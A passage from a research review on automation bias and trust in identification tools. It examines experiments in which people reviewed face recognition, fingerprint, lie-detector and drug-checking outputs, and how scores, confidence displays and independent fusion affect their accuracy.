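The labels in both studies were wrong far more often than those of a good face recognition system. Carragher and Hancock used an error rate closer to that of a real system. In five experiments, British adults recruited online first judged 84 pairs of faces without help. Some then judged another 84 with a simulated system's answers, while a control group continued unaided. The simulation was based on a real neural network that had made no mistakes on these photographs, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few pairs.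 In the first four experiments, they mostly chose the pairs on which the network had been closest to its threshold.

| Simulated system | System alone | People before help | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Participants knew its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Participants did not know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
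| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor system, accuracy known | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not known | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate system improved people's performance, but people using one always did worse than the system alone. In the first experiment, participants with the system got an average of about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got two wrong. They must therefore have overruled at least 12 correct answers on average, although they knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time. They also tended to follow its mistakes. When it wrongly labelled pairs "same", their accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than people had managed unaided.

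The most troubling result came when the system was wrong only on pairs that 89% to 99% of people had judged correctly without help. Someone who judged those pairs as accurately as people had unaided, and accepted all the system's other answers, would have scored over 99%. Participants averaged 83%, and they judged those pairs less accurately when they saw the system's wrong answer.

The poor system didn't make people noticeably worse, even when they hadn't been told how poor it was, so they weren't simply copying its answers. They seem to have had some sense of how good the system was overall, but much less of whether it was right about each pair.

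A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they reject enough false matches. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a true match and accepting a false one, but these errors are not equally bad in a police search.

### Scores and criminal records

Adding a similarity score to the verdict made no reliable difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. Scores also made little difference to whom participants identified in the robbery experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, which assigned them at random. Participants who named someone chose the three candidates almost equally often, although the 149 participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two.

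In a second task, the participants read a detail about each candidate's past instead of a score. The researchers had again assigned these details at random. Of the 84 participants who named someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had been in prison during the robbery, and 23% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

These two studies don't prove that a criminal record biases reviewers while a score does not. The scores appeared with white faces and the personal details with Black faces, but most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race. The participants also did badly on an attention check, so some may have noticed the word "prison" and missed that being in prison gave the man an alibi. Still, these studies and the fingerprint experiments suggest that a number beside a candidate affects the final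 choice less than a verdict, a high rank or a suspicious past.

### Passport staff and lists of eight

Most of these face experiments asked people about one pair of faces at a time, but a search returns a list. White, Dunn and colleagues modelled their task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) on an Australian check for passport fraud. In that check, software compares a new applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, and staff look through the closest matches for the same person under another name.

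The researchers used real passport photographs and commercial software that searched a database of more than a million photographs. Each list had eight faces, and half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, the earlier photograph was nearly ten years old on average. In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% but caught no frauds.

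A list is harder to judge than a pair partly because it gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of accepting each of eight strangers, independently, they would accept at least one on 57% of the lists that didn't contain the applicant. The strangers are also hard to rule out because the software picks them from a million people for their resemblance to the applicant.

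A second experiment tested 24 passport officers, who used the software daily and had an average of eight years in the job. They did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day on detailed comparisons, scored about 20 percentage points higher than both groups. The same software had put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches on a benchmark of police photographs. The benchmark used different images, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the people reading the lists probably caused much of the error in the passport check.

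In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained. Practice may not help much because officers rarely find out when they have passed a fraudulent application.

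### Trained examiners, poor images and rare errors

Results from untrained volunteers apply to many real searches. According to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it, and untrained users across seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Whether specialists do better than untrained reviewers probably depends on which of the two measures from signal detection theory is used. The seven examiners in the passport study were much better at picking out the right face, and Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to detect more false matches than their volunteers did. There is less reason to think that training protects people from irrelevant information. The fingerprint examiners who were influenced by a candidate's rank were all qualified experts. In an older experiment that Stewart and Kukucka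 describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

The volunteers in the study of four algorithms saw frontal photographs with even lighting and plain backgrounds. A blurred surveillance frame shows a reviewer less detail, so *d'* would probably be lower. These results are a poor basis for estimating how much lower, since poor images can also change which strangers the software confuses. Reviewers are also more easily swayed by suggestion when the evidence is poor. The older fingerprint experiment found that case information had a stronger effect on difficult prints than on easy ones.

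Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they would be in practice. Three-quarters of the pairs from the four algorithms were false matches, half the labels in the 2020 experiment were wrong, and even the best simulated system made two errors in 84. European guidance for automated passport gates calls for a false acceptance rate below 0.1%, and few travellers are impostors. An officer at the gates could approve many correct matches in a row before seeing a wrong one.

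Such a run could easily shift the criterion towards "same". At the strictest setting, the 801 volunteers leaned slightly towards "different", with a criterion of 0.18. If they had leaned just as far towards "same", with the same *d'*, they would have accepted 79% of the true matches and 33% of the false ones, instead of 67% and 21%. This is only an illustration, because none of these experiments measured what happens when errors are that rare. But it suggests that a reviewer who almost never sees a false match could accept more than 21% of them.

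### What this means for people who read spectra

None of the drug-checking studies described earlier tested whether technicians overrule a model's wrong answers. The results for faces are a poor substitute, because people have specialised brain systems for recognising faces but have to learn to read a spectrum. A trace of fentanyl may also leave no sign in the spectrum that even an expert could see.

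Signal detection theory still helps to interpret Ti and colleagues' comparison of technicians with a neural network. The technicians detected 64.7% of the strip-positive samples and raised about five false alarms among roughly 1,320 negative ones. These rates give a *d'* of about 3.1 and a criterion of about 1.2, a very strong bias towards "no fentanyl". The network had a *d'* of about 3.6 and a criterion close to 0. By this reckoning, the network read spectra somewhat better, but most of the difference in detection came from the technicians' reluctance to report fentanyl without clear evidence. With the same *d'* and a criterion of 0, the technicians would have detected about 94% of the positive samples and raised false alarms on about 6% of the negative ones.

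That estimate assumes that the evidence for fentanyl varies in the same way in positive and negative samples, which may well be false if many positive samples contain only traces. Asking technicians to rate their confidence, as in the face experiments, would help to check this assumption. To measure automation bias, researchers could show technicians spectra from samples with known laboratory results, some with a correct suggestion from the software, some with a wrong one and some with none. The technicians should also be able to request a strip or a laboratory test, since one who distrusts a wrong suggestion enough to test again has already caught the mistake.

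## Why do people come to trust or distrust a tool?

People who work with an identification tool rarely learn whether its answers were right. Their trust must therefore rest largely on things such as how often its answers match their own, what they have heard about its accuracy, their training and who will be blamed for a mistake. Clients of a drug-checking service know even less about the tool, so their trust depends heavily on the staff and the organisation running the service.

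### What users can see of a tool's record

Agreeing with a tool can change people's minds about it, even though agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. A user who is wrong will think that a correct tool has made a mistake. In a follow-up to Carragher and Hancock's experiments with simulated face recognition, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the system's verdict shown. Apart from three worked examples, they never learned whether a verdict was right. But their average trust in the system rose from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and 14 of the 30 people who hadn't trusted it to help them said afterwards that it had helped.

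A long run of correct answers can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments, people gained about as much from a system that erred on easy pairs as from one that erred on hard pairs, even though obvious mistakes might be expected to make users doubt its other answers and take more care.

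Stating a tool's accuracy has a limited effect. The researchers in the follow-up repeatedly told participants that the system was right 95% of the time, and excluded anyone who couldn't recall the figure. The average participant still expected to score only 81.5% with its help, and 127 of the 160 expected to do worse than the system would alone. Many of them apparently planned to overrule it.

### Trust and self-confidence

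Whether people follow a tool also depends on how good they think they are without it. In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed measuring this by subtracting a person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the machine. In the follow-up, participants rated both out of 10 before they used the system. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with its help, below the system's own 95%. Accuracy tended to improve more among participants who trusted the system more relative to their own ability, with a correlation of 0.32.

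The researchers compared people of different ability by measuring each person's gain as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 made half the possible improvement, as did someone who went from 36 to 38. Participants who expected the system to outperform them made a median of 60% of the possible improvement. The 25 who thought they were better than the system made only 22%, although the two groups had been about equally accurate alone. Self-confidence before the task had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.12), so a reviewer's certainty is a weak reason to let them overrule the software.

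Trust also had a cost, which shows up on the two pairs that the system got wrong for each participant.

| | Trusted the system (130 people) | Did not trust it (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median improvement in accuracy | 10 percentage points | 6.25 percentage points |
| Correct answers on two such pairs, without the system's verdict | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| Correct answers on two such pairs, with its wrong verdict | 1.06 | 1.33 |

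People who trusted the system and people who doubted it both did worse when they saw the wrong verdict, and the drop was larger among those who trusted it. This part of the result is tentative because it depends on two pairs per person and only 30 doubters.

### Why the same trust can help or harm

Suppose that a reviewer accepts the tool's verdict on a share *q* of cases, without regard to whether it is right, and uses their own judgement on the rest. If the tool's accuracy is *a* and the reviewer's is *h*, then on average:

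accuracy together = *h* + *q* × (*a* − *h*)

Accepting more of a tool's verdicts raises a reviewer's accuracy if the tool is more accurate than the reviewer and lowers it if the tool is less accurate. For a reviewer who is right 82% of the time, accepting 90% of the verdicts instead of half raises accuracy from 88.5% to 93.7% if the tool is right 95% of the time. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 76% to about 71%. By the same calculation, the average participant in the follow-up behaved like someone who accepted about 71% of the verdicts.

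A reviewer who accepts verdicts this indiscriminately can never do better than both the tool and their own unaided judgement, because that requires accepting the right verdicts and rejecting the wrong ones. In the follow-up, 37 people beat the system, and 15 of them got every pair right. The 74 who at least matched it had been more accurate alone than the rest (85.7% compared with 79.2%), and people with more trust in the system tended to score higher with its help. The best reviewers may therefore combine skill with a willingness to accept help. But the researchers picked out this group after seeing the scores, and with only 40 pairs, some people in it were probably lucky.

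Trust does harm only if it stays high when the tool is poor. People in Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments seem to have partly discounted a poor system. The danger is greater when a tool's performance falls without visible signs, as when police run dark surveillance frames through software known for performing well on passport photographs.

The follow-up is only a rough guide to casework. Its participants were members of the public who judged one pair at a time, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The researchers also measured participants' trust rather than manipulating it, so the more trusting people may have gained more for some other reason. An agency should not use the study to justify making its reviewers more trusting, especially where accepting a false match does more harm than rejecting a true one.

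### Training: cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under to match the cadets. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

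| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (switched to the AI's wrong answer), share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion (did not switch to the AI's correct answer), share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The difference in automation bias is large, but the figures for algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. According to the paper, this analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But its totals of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public are close to the roughly 520 and 1,560 expected if every easier trial with AI advice were included. If they were all included, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as averse, and the true rate of rejecting useful advice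 would be well below 44%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets showed less automation bias because West Point trains them in technology and decision-making, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, little better than guessing. People who can see the right answer for themselves have less reason to change their answer. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

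The study gives firmer evidence on how people respond to information about testing, because the researchers varied that information at random. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The information made almost no difference to how often members of the public switched. Neither group showed a clear difference in how it responded to AI and human advisers. The two groups had similar average scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a survey of attitudes alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

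Matching wing shapes to a guide under time pressure is more like checking a spectrum for known peaks than comparing faces. But participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, whereas a face examiner usually starts from the software's candidate list. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good tool's would be.

The time limits imitate a heavy workload, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Other experiments have found that people compare faces less accurately when they are rushed and towards the end of a long session. Tired examiners who notice their accuracy falling could reasonably rely more on the software without trusting it any more than before.

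### Responsibility and accusations

A reviewer may also resist a machine's answer because acting on it means accusing someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied this with an invented AI lie detector. They asked 373 people to read short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of them deceptive. Each account came with the detector's verdict, and participants knew whether the detector was accurate 54% or 89% of the time. Both the detector and the participants rated each account from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true").

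Participants placed their own answers an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's when its result was "lie", but only 5 points closer to "lie" when its result was "true". They moved further from "lie" results when the detector was 54% accurate (22 points) than when it was 89% accurate (17 points), so accuracy did affect their judgement. Even so, they made poor use of the better detector. Its chance of scoring a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie was 0.90 on its own, but only 0.76 after participants adjusted its answers. As in the face experiment, people who thought they were better than the machine tended to change its answers more.

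Loconte and colleagues also found that the more confident the detector's accusation of lying, the further participants' judgments moved away from it. They suggest that participants resisted because people usually assume others are honest, and because accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. The experiment tested neither explanation directly, and a wrong accusation in it had no consequences.

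The response scale could explain much of the pattern more simply. Someone who ignored the detector and rated every account +20 would be 25 points from a confident "true" of +45 but 65 points from a confident "lie" of −45. A general tendency to believe people could therefore look like resistance to confident accusations. The researchers had also assigned the detector's confidence at random, so its confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its less confident ones.

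Counting on this reluctance as a safeguard in face recognition would be unwise, since most participants in the robbery experiment named an innocent man. Unlike a stranger's account of a car accident, a request to find a robber among several faces suggests that one of the people shown is guilty.

The studies of fingerprint examiners and passport officers recorded their decisions but not their opinions of the software, so they cannot show whether the examiners made more false identifications near the top of a list because they trusted the ranking. The ranking could have influenced even examiners who distrusted it, for example by drawing their attention to some prints first. Asking examiners about their trust during such an experiment would help to separate these explanations.

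### What drug-checking clients and staff think of the tests

Most research on trust in drug checking comes from interviews and surveys. The review *Contextual factors affecting the implementation of drug checking for harm reduction* covers 29 studies published up to July 2022. Clients wanted accurate results and worried that infrared scans would miss small amounts of potent drugs. Staff worried that a false negative could harm someone and that they could be held liable for it.

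People can feel confident using a test and still get wrong results. In the studies of take-home fentanyl strips that the review describes, at least 90% of participants felt confident using them. But in one of these programmes, 27.6% of the methamphetamine samples that people tested at home were positive, compared with 5.2% of those tested on site. The samples may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest many false positives, probably because people had not diluted the drugs enough.

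Clients sometimes hear about these problems. In *How do we understand the value of drug checking*, some said strips were hard to use correctly or that they had heard the results could be wrong. One described using strips constantly until learning that methamphetamine has to be tested in enough water. In *Everyone says 'safe sex' but no one ever says 'safe drugs'* (Ondocsin, Moran and colleagues, 2025), a provider blamed false positives mostly on user error. Some providers in *Insights from Drug Checking Programs* were cautious about strips because of high rates of false results, but still valued them alongside other tests. In *A thematic analysis of MDMA-related harm and harm reduction experiences and knowledge*, a New Zealand study, MDMA users often thought home colour tests were unreliable, and those with experience of drug checking mostly preferred to use a service.

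Staff also have to decide whether they can work with an instrument. Staff at one US programme described in the review became so frustrated with a mass spectrometer that the programme switched to infrared for outreach visits. In a Chicago pilot, staff struggled to interpret samples when the technologies gave conflicting results. These experiences involved strips and spectrometers, so they are a poor guide to how technicians would regard a trained model.

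A client may trust a test and still have good reasons not to use it. In an Australian survey of people who use party drugs, 80% said they would wait an hour for a result, and 61% said they would wait a week if that made it more reliable. According to a Canadian study, even three to six minutes could be too long for people in opioid withdrawal. A provider told Ondocsin and colleagues that the 10 milligrams needed for a test could cost someone in withdrawal about $2 and use up a tenth of a dose.

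An accurate result can also fail to tell people what they want to know. One San Francisco client, asked about fentanyl in methamphetamine, replied, "I have concerns about no fentanyl being in my fentanyl." Someone who buys fentanyl deliberately learns little from a positive fentanyl test strip.

### Trust in the person and the service

In *Recommendations from people who use drugs in Philadelphia, PA*, trust in the staff was critical to people's willingness to use a service. They wanted honest, welcoming staff who would not judge them, and many said a formal manner would put them off. Eight said the service needed staff with experience of drug use, while three would trust medical personnel to run it. Participants in other studies wanted skilled technicians as well as peers.

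Trust in a tool also depends on the organisation that offers it. Clients who had used San Francisco's spectrometry service were enthusiastic about it, but some warned Ondocsin and colleagues that homeless people in particular were suspicious of anything official. Many clients doubted that the city would design a service for their benefit. Ondocsin and colleagues recruited clients through harm reduction programmes, including three at the drug-checking site, so they probably missed some of the people who distrusted such services most.

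Much of this distrust concerns what might happen to the client, not whether the result is correct. The 27 potential users interviewed for *What is needed for implementing drug checking services* saw significant risks in using a service and wanted it to be confidential and anonymous. The 57 people interviewed for *It'd Be Nice to Know if You're About to Have Drain Cleaner*, before a service opened in Queensland, were also concerned about confidentiality, among other things. In the Australian survey, 97% of respondents would use a service that gave them their results privately, but only 36% would accept results through a public channel such as a website. The same share, 97%, would use a service if the police stayed away from it.

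At one US drug-checking service, average monthly visits fell from 42 to 23 after a local initiative increased policing. Without a comparison site, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the police, but a more accurate spectrometer would not have removed the fear of arrest. Some staff also became uncomfortable offering mobile checks after learning that testing traces of a drug could give the police grounds to arrest them, which particularly worried those with criminal records.

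Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, measured trust in a person and in a tool separately. In their study, 157 people took part in a simulated session with a university adviser who helped them choose courses. In some sessions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, and either the adviser or an AI assistant corrected it before the schedule was final. Participants who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again, but they did not trust the AI more when it caught the mistake.

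The participants, like drug-checking clients, depended on an expert whose advice they could not verify. If clients react as the participants did, a client who learns that a laboratory has corrected a technician's result may trust the technician less without trusting the laboratory more. But choosing courses is far less risky than taking an unknown drug, and the AI in the experiment was never wrong.

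Clients who trust the staff could also trust the test results too much. A technician's honesty and discretion are good reasons to bring in a sample, but they do not help an infrared scan detect 1% fentanyl. The interviews show that trusted staff make people more willing to have their drugs checked, but not whether clients who trust the staff are more likely to treat a negative result as proof that a drug is absent.

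## What helps people rely on a tool only when it is right?

A warning that makes people follow a tool less often will stop them from accepting some of its mistakes, but will also make them reject more of its correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts reliance as appropriate only if people can tell a tool's correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly.

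*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied the detail of an AI's advice and the explanations that came with it. These changes affected how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to cause an error as to correct one.

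### How people and machines score together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, it compared them in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

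Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to these results. It mattered far more whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

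Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Their result therefore applies to people reviewing AI output, and provides little evidence about other ways of combining the two judgements.

The same researchers published a second meta-analysis in October 2026, covering only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature, choose 420 papers and extract the results. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35.

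Compared with working alone, people gained more from an AI when it explained its answers. That is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because people can also gain by following a better tool more often. Results also tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, even compared with the better of the two alone. Both findings are exploratory, and humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it is a poor guide to the random forests that researchers have tried on drug spectra.

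### Showing the machine's confidence

People can use a displayed probability to decide which answers to check if the tool's errors tend to come with low confidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only some of the errors come with low confidence. They asked 272 Americans to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most participants also saw predictions from a random forest, which was right in 80% of the cases. After each case, all participants learned whether they had answered correctly.

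| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, which is rare in this field. One likely reason is that the people and the AI were about equally accurate on their own.

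The forest made eight errors in the 40 scored cases, which the researchers had chosen so that its confidence was low on four of the errors and misleadingly high on the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence followed the wrong prediction less often when confidence was low and more often when it was high. A service that wants to display confidence should therefore find out beforehand how many of its tool's errors are made with high confidence.

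For faces, the usual equivalent is the similarity score. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 10% were of different people. Participants judged each pair first on their own, then with help from real face recognition software. In one experiment they saw the software's similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, and in another they saw only "match" or "mismatch".

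Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the software's score or only its verdict. But seeing only the verdict made them more inclined to answer "match", and overconfident on difficult pairs. That favours showing the score, since a false match is the more dangerous error in a police search. However, the software made no mistakes on these pairs, so the experiments can't show whether a score near the threshold helps people catch one. Participants knew the software had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, yet all of them did worse than it did.

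These results also qualify Carragher and Hancock's earlier finding that adding a score to a verdict made no reliable difference to accuracy. Their participants answered only "same" or "different", which could have hidden a change in confidence.

### Explanations and known weaknesses

An explanation helps someone catch an error if they can check it against something they know. The coloured spectra described earlier, for example, are useful to a technician who knows where the drug's peaks should be. For someone without that knowledge, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

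*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more errors than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Expertise gave some protection. With the label alone, tutors answered 66% of these questions incorrectly, compared with 75.5% for online participants.

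Telling people about a tool's weaknesses could help more, because they would know where to look for errors. In a study of skin-lesion software, Ventura and colleagues gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to the same model. Some saw no examples of its output, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A further group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's answer. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

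The warning had small and inconsistent effects. People who received it gave different ratings on some measures from people who saw no examples, but it had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people's ratings of individual predictions were from the model's actual performance, while the particular set of 15 cases explained about 30%.

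Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience with the model mattered more than what they had read about it, but their measure makes this look more certain than it is. Some sets contained more wrong predictions than others, so the gap between ratings and performance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%. The study also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. People only rated the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether the warning would have led anyone to reject a wrong one.

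Telling people how accurate a tool is on similar cases seems more promising than telling them how accurate it is overall. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where their random forest would go wrong. They used the tree to group similar people, and showed the forest's accuracy for that person's group beside each prediction. Participants did better with this figure than without any AI, but telling them that the forest was 80% accurate overall made no significant difference.

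The group-specific figure calibrated trust slightly better than the forest's own confidence, but the difference was not significant. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the forest's errors, so a more accurate tree might have helped more. To build such a tree for a drug-checking model, a service would need many laboratory-confirmed examples of the model's mistakes.

### Judging before the machine answers

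People who must give their own answer before seeing the machine's can't simply copy it, and they will notice when the two disagree. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this requirement reduced overreliance and could improve joint performance. Answering first gives people more reason to examine the evidence, but it may also make them defend their first answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of this second effect, covering 206 trials in which the first answers of 27 participants differed from the AI's. Each additional unit of confidence in the first answer reduced the odds of switching by 42%, after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were right. Sticking with a confident first answer would be useful if confident people were usually right, but in the follow-up to Carragher and Hancock's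 face experiments, self-confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed a larger experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. When GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, disagreed with them, they followed it about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

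With a weaker AI, the same kind of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest the workers gained from being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The analysis covers only trials where workers answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show how much of the resistance to GPT-4o came from answering first.

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer is also little protection if that first judgement is poor. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs, compared with a quarter when mismatches made up half. A border officer who judges every traveller first would still miss many of the rare impostors, so something else has to prompt a second look.

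### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Removing a cue is a more direct remedy than asking people to resist it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that some fingerprint examiners want laboratories to remove the scores from candidate lists and shuffle the order. These changes would prevent the extra false identifications that examiners make at the top of a list because they expect the match to be there.

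Hiding rank and score from examiners has a drawback, because both are usually informative. If an examiner stops at the first convincing match, moving the true match from first place to a random place in a list of 20 raises the average number of comparisons from one to 10.5. Extra comparisons take time and give a tired examiner more chances to make a mistake.

In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers had shuffled the list without their knowledge. The examiners may have looked too quickly at candidates near the bottom because they expected the software to have put the match near the top. Examiners who knew that the order was random would not have that reason to hurry. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether shuffling the list and telling examiners about it would reduce false identifications, or how many extra misses it would cause.

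The case for hiding scores from people who compare faces is mixed. Randomly assigned scores changed how similar people thought the faces were but not whom they identified, and in Mueller and colleagues' experiments the score seemed less misleading than a verdict alone. An agency that has to show reviewers the software's result may therefore do better to show the score instead of the verdict, or to hide both until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The case for hiding criminal records is stronger, because they did affect whom people identified and are irrelevant to whether two faces match.

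### Averaging two independent judgements

An organisation can hide the machine's answer from the reviewer and still use it. The person and the machine can judge the evidence separately, and a fixed rule then combines their ratings. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) call this independent fusion in *Unlocking the power of partnership*.

They used an existing test in which 73 people had rated 84 pairs of faces from 1 (certain that they showed the same person) to 5 (certain that they did not). The group included 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students and 14 people attending a professional meeting on facial identification. A neural network from 2015 had measured how far apart the two faces in each pair were. The researchers stretched its distances to fit the human scale:

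scaled distance = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min) × (*h*max − *h*min) + *h*min

Here *s* is the network's distance for the pair, *s*min and *s*max are its smallest and largest distances in the test, and *h*min and *h*max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the distances ran from 10 to 50, a distance of 20 would become 2 on the five-point scale. If the person had rated the pair 4, the combined rating would be 3.

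The study measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as in the tests of drug classifiers. Here, AUC is the chance that a random pair of different people gets a higher "different" rating than a random pair of the same person, counting ties as half.

The network had an AUC of 0.947, higher than most of the people's. Averaging its ratings with a person's usually gave a better result than either alone if the two were similarly accurate. The benefit shrank as the gap between their AUCs grew (correlation −0.90). Phillips and colleagues put the largest useful gap at 0.092, so a person with an AUC as low as 0.855 could still improve the network's result.

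### Why the gap matters

Signal detection theory explains why a less accurate person can help and why there is a limit. Suppose that the person's and the machine's ratings have the same spread, and that *r* is the correlation between their random errors. If *d'*₁ and *d'*₂ measure how well each separates true matches from false ones, the average of their ratings has:

combined *d'* = (*d'*₁ + *d'*₂) / √[2 × (1 + *r*)]

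Averaging cancels some of the errors that the two do not share. It also gives the weaker judge as much influence as the stronger one. For a machine with a *d'* of 2, the results would be:

| Person's *d'* | Combined, unrelated errors | Combined, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.44 |

A person half as good as the machine helps if the two make unrelated errors, but does harm if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The largest gap in ability at which the person still helps therefore depends on how different their errors are. On these assumptions, a break-even point of 0.855 for the person implies a correlation of about 0.37.

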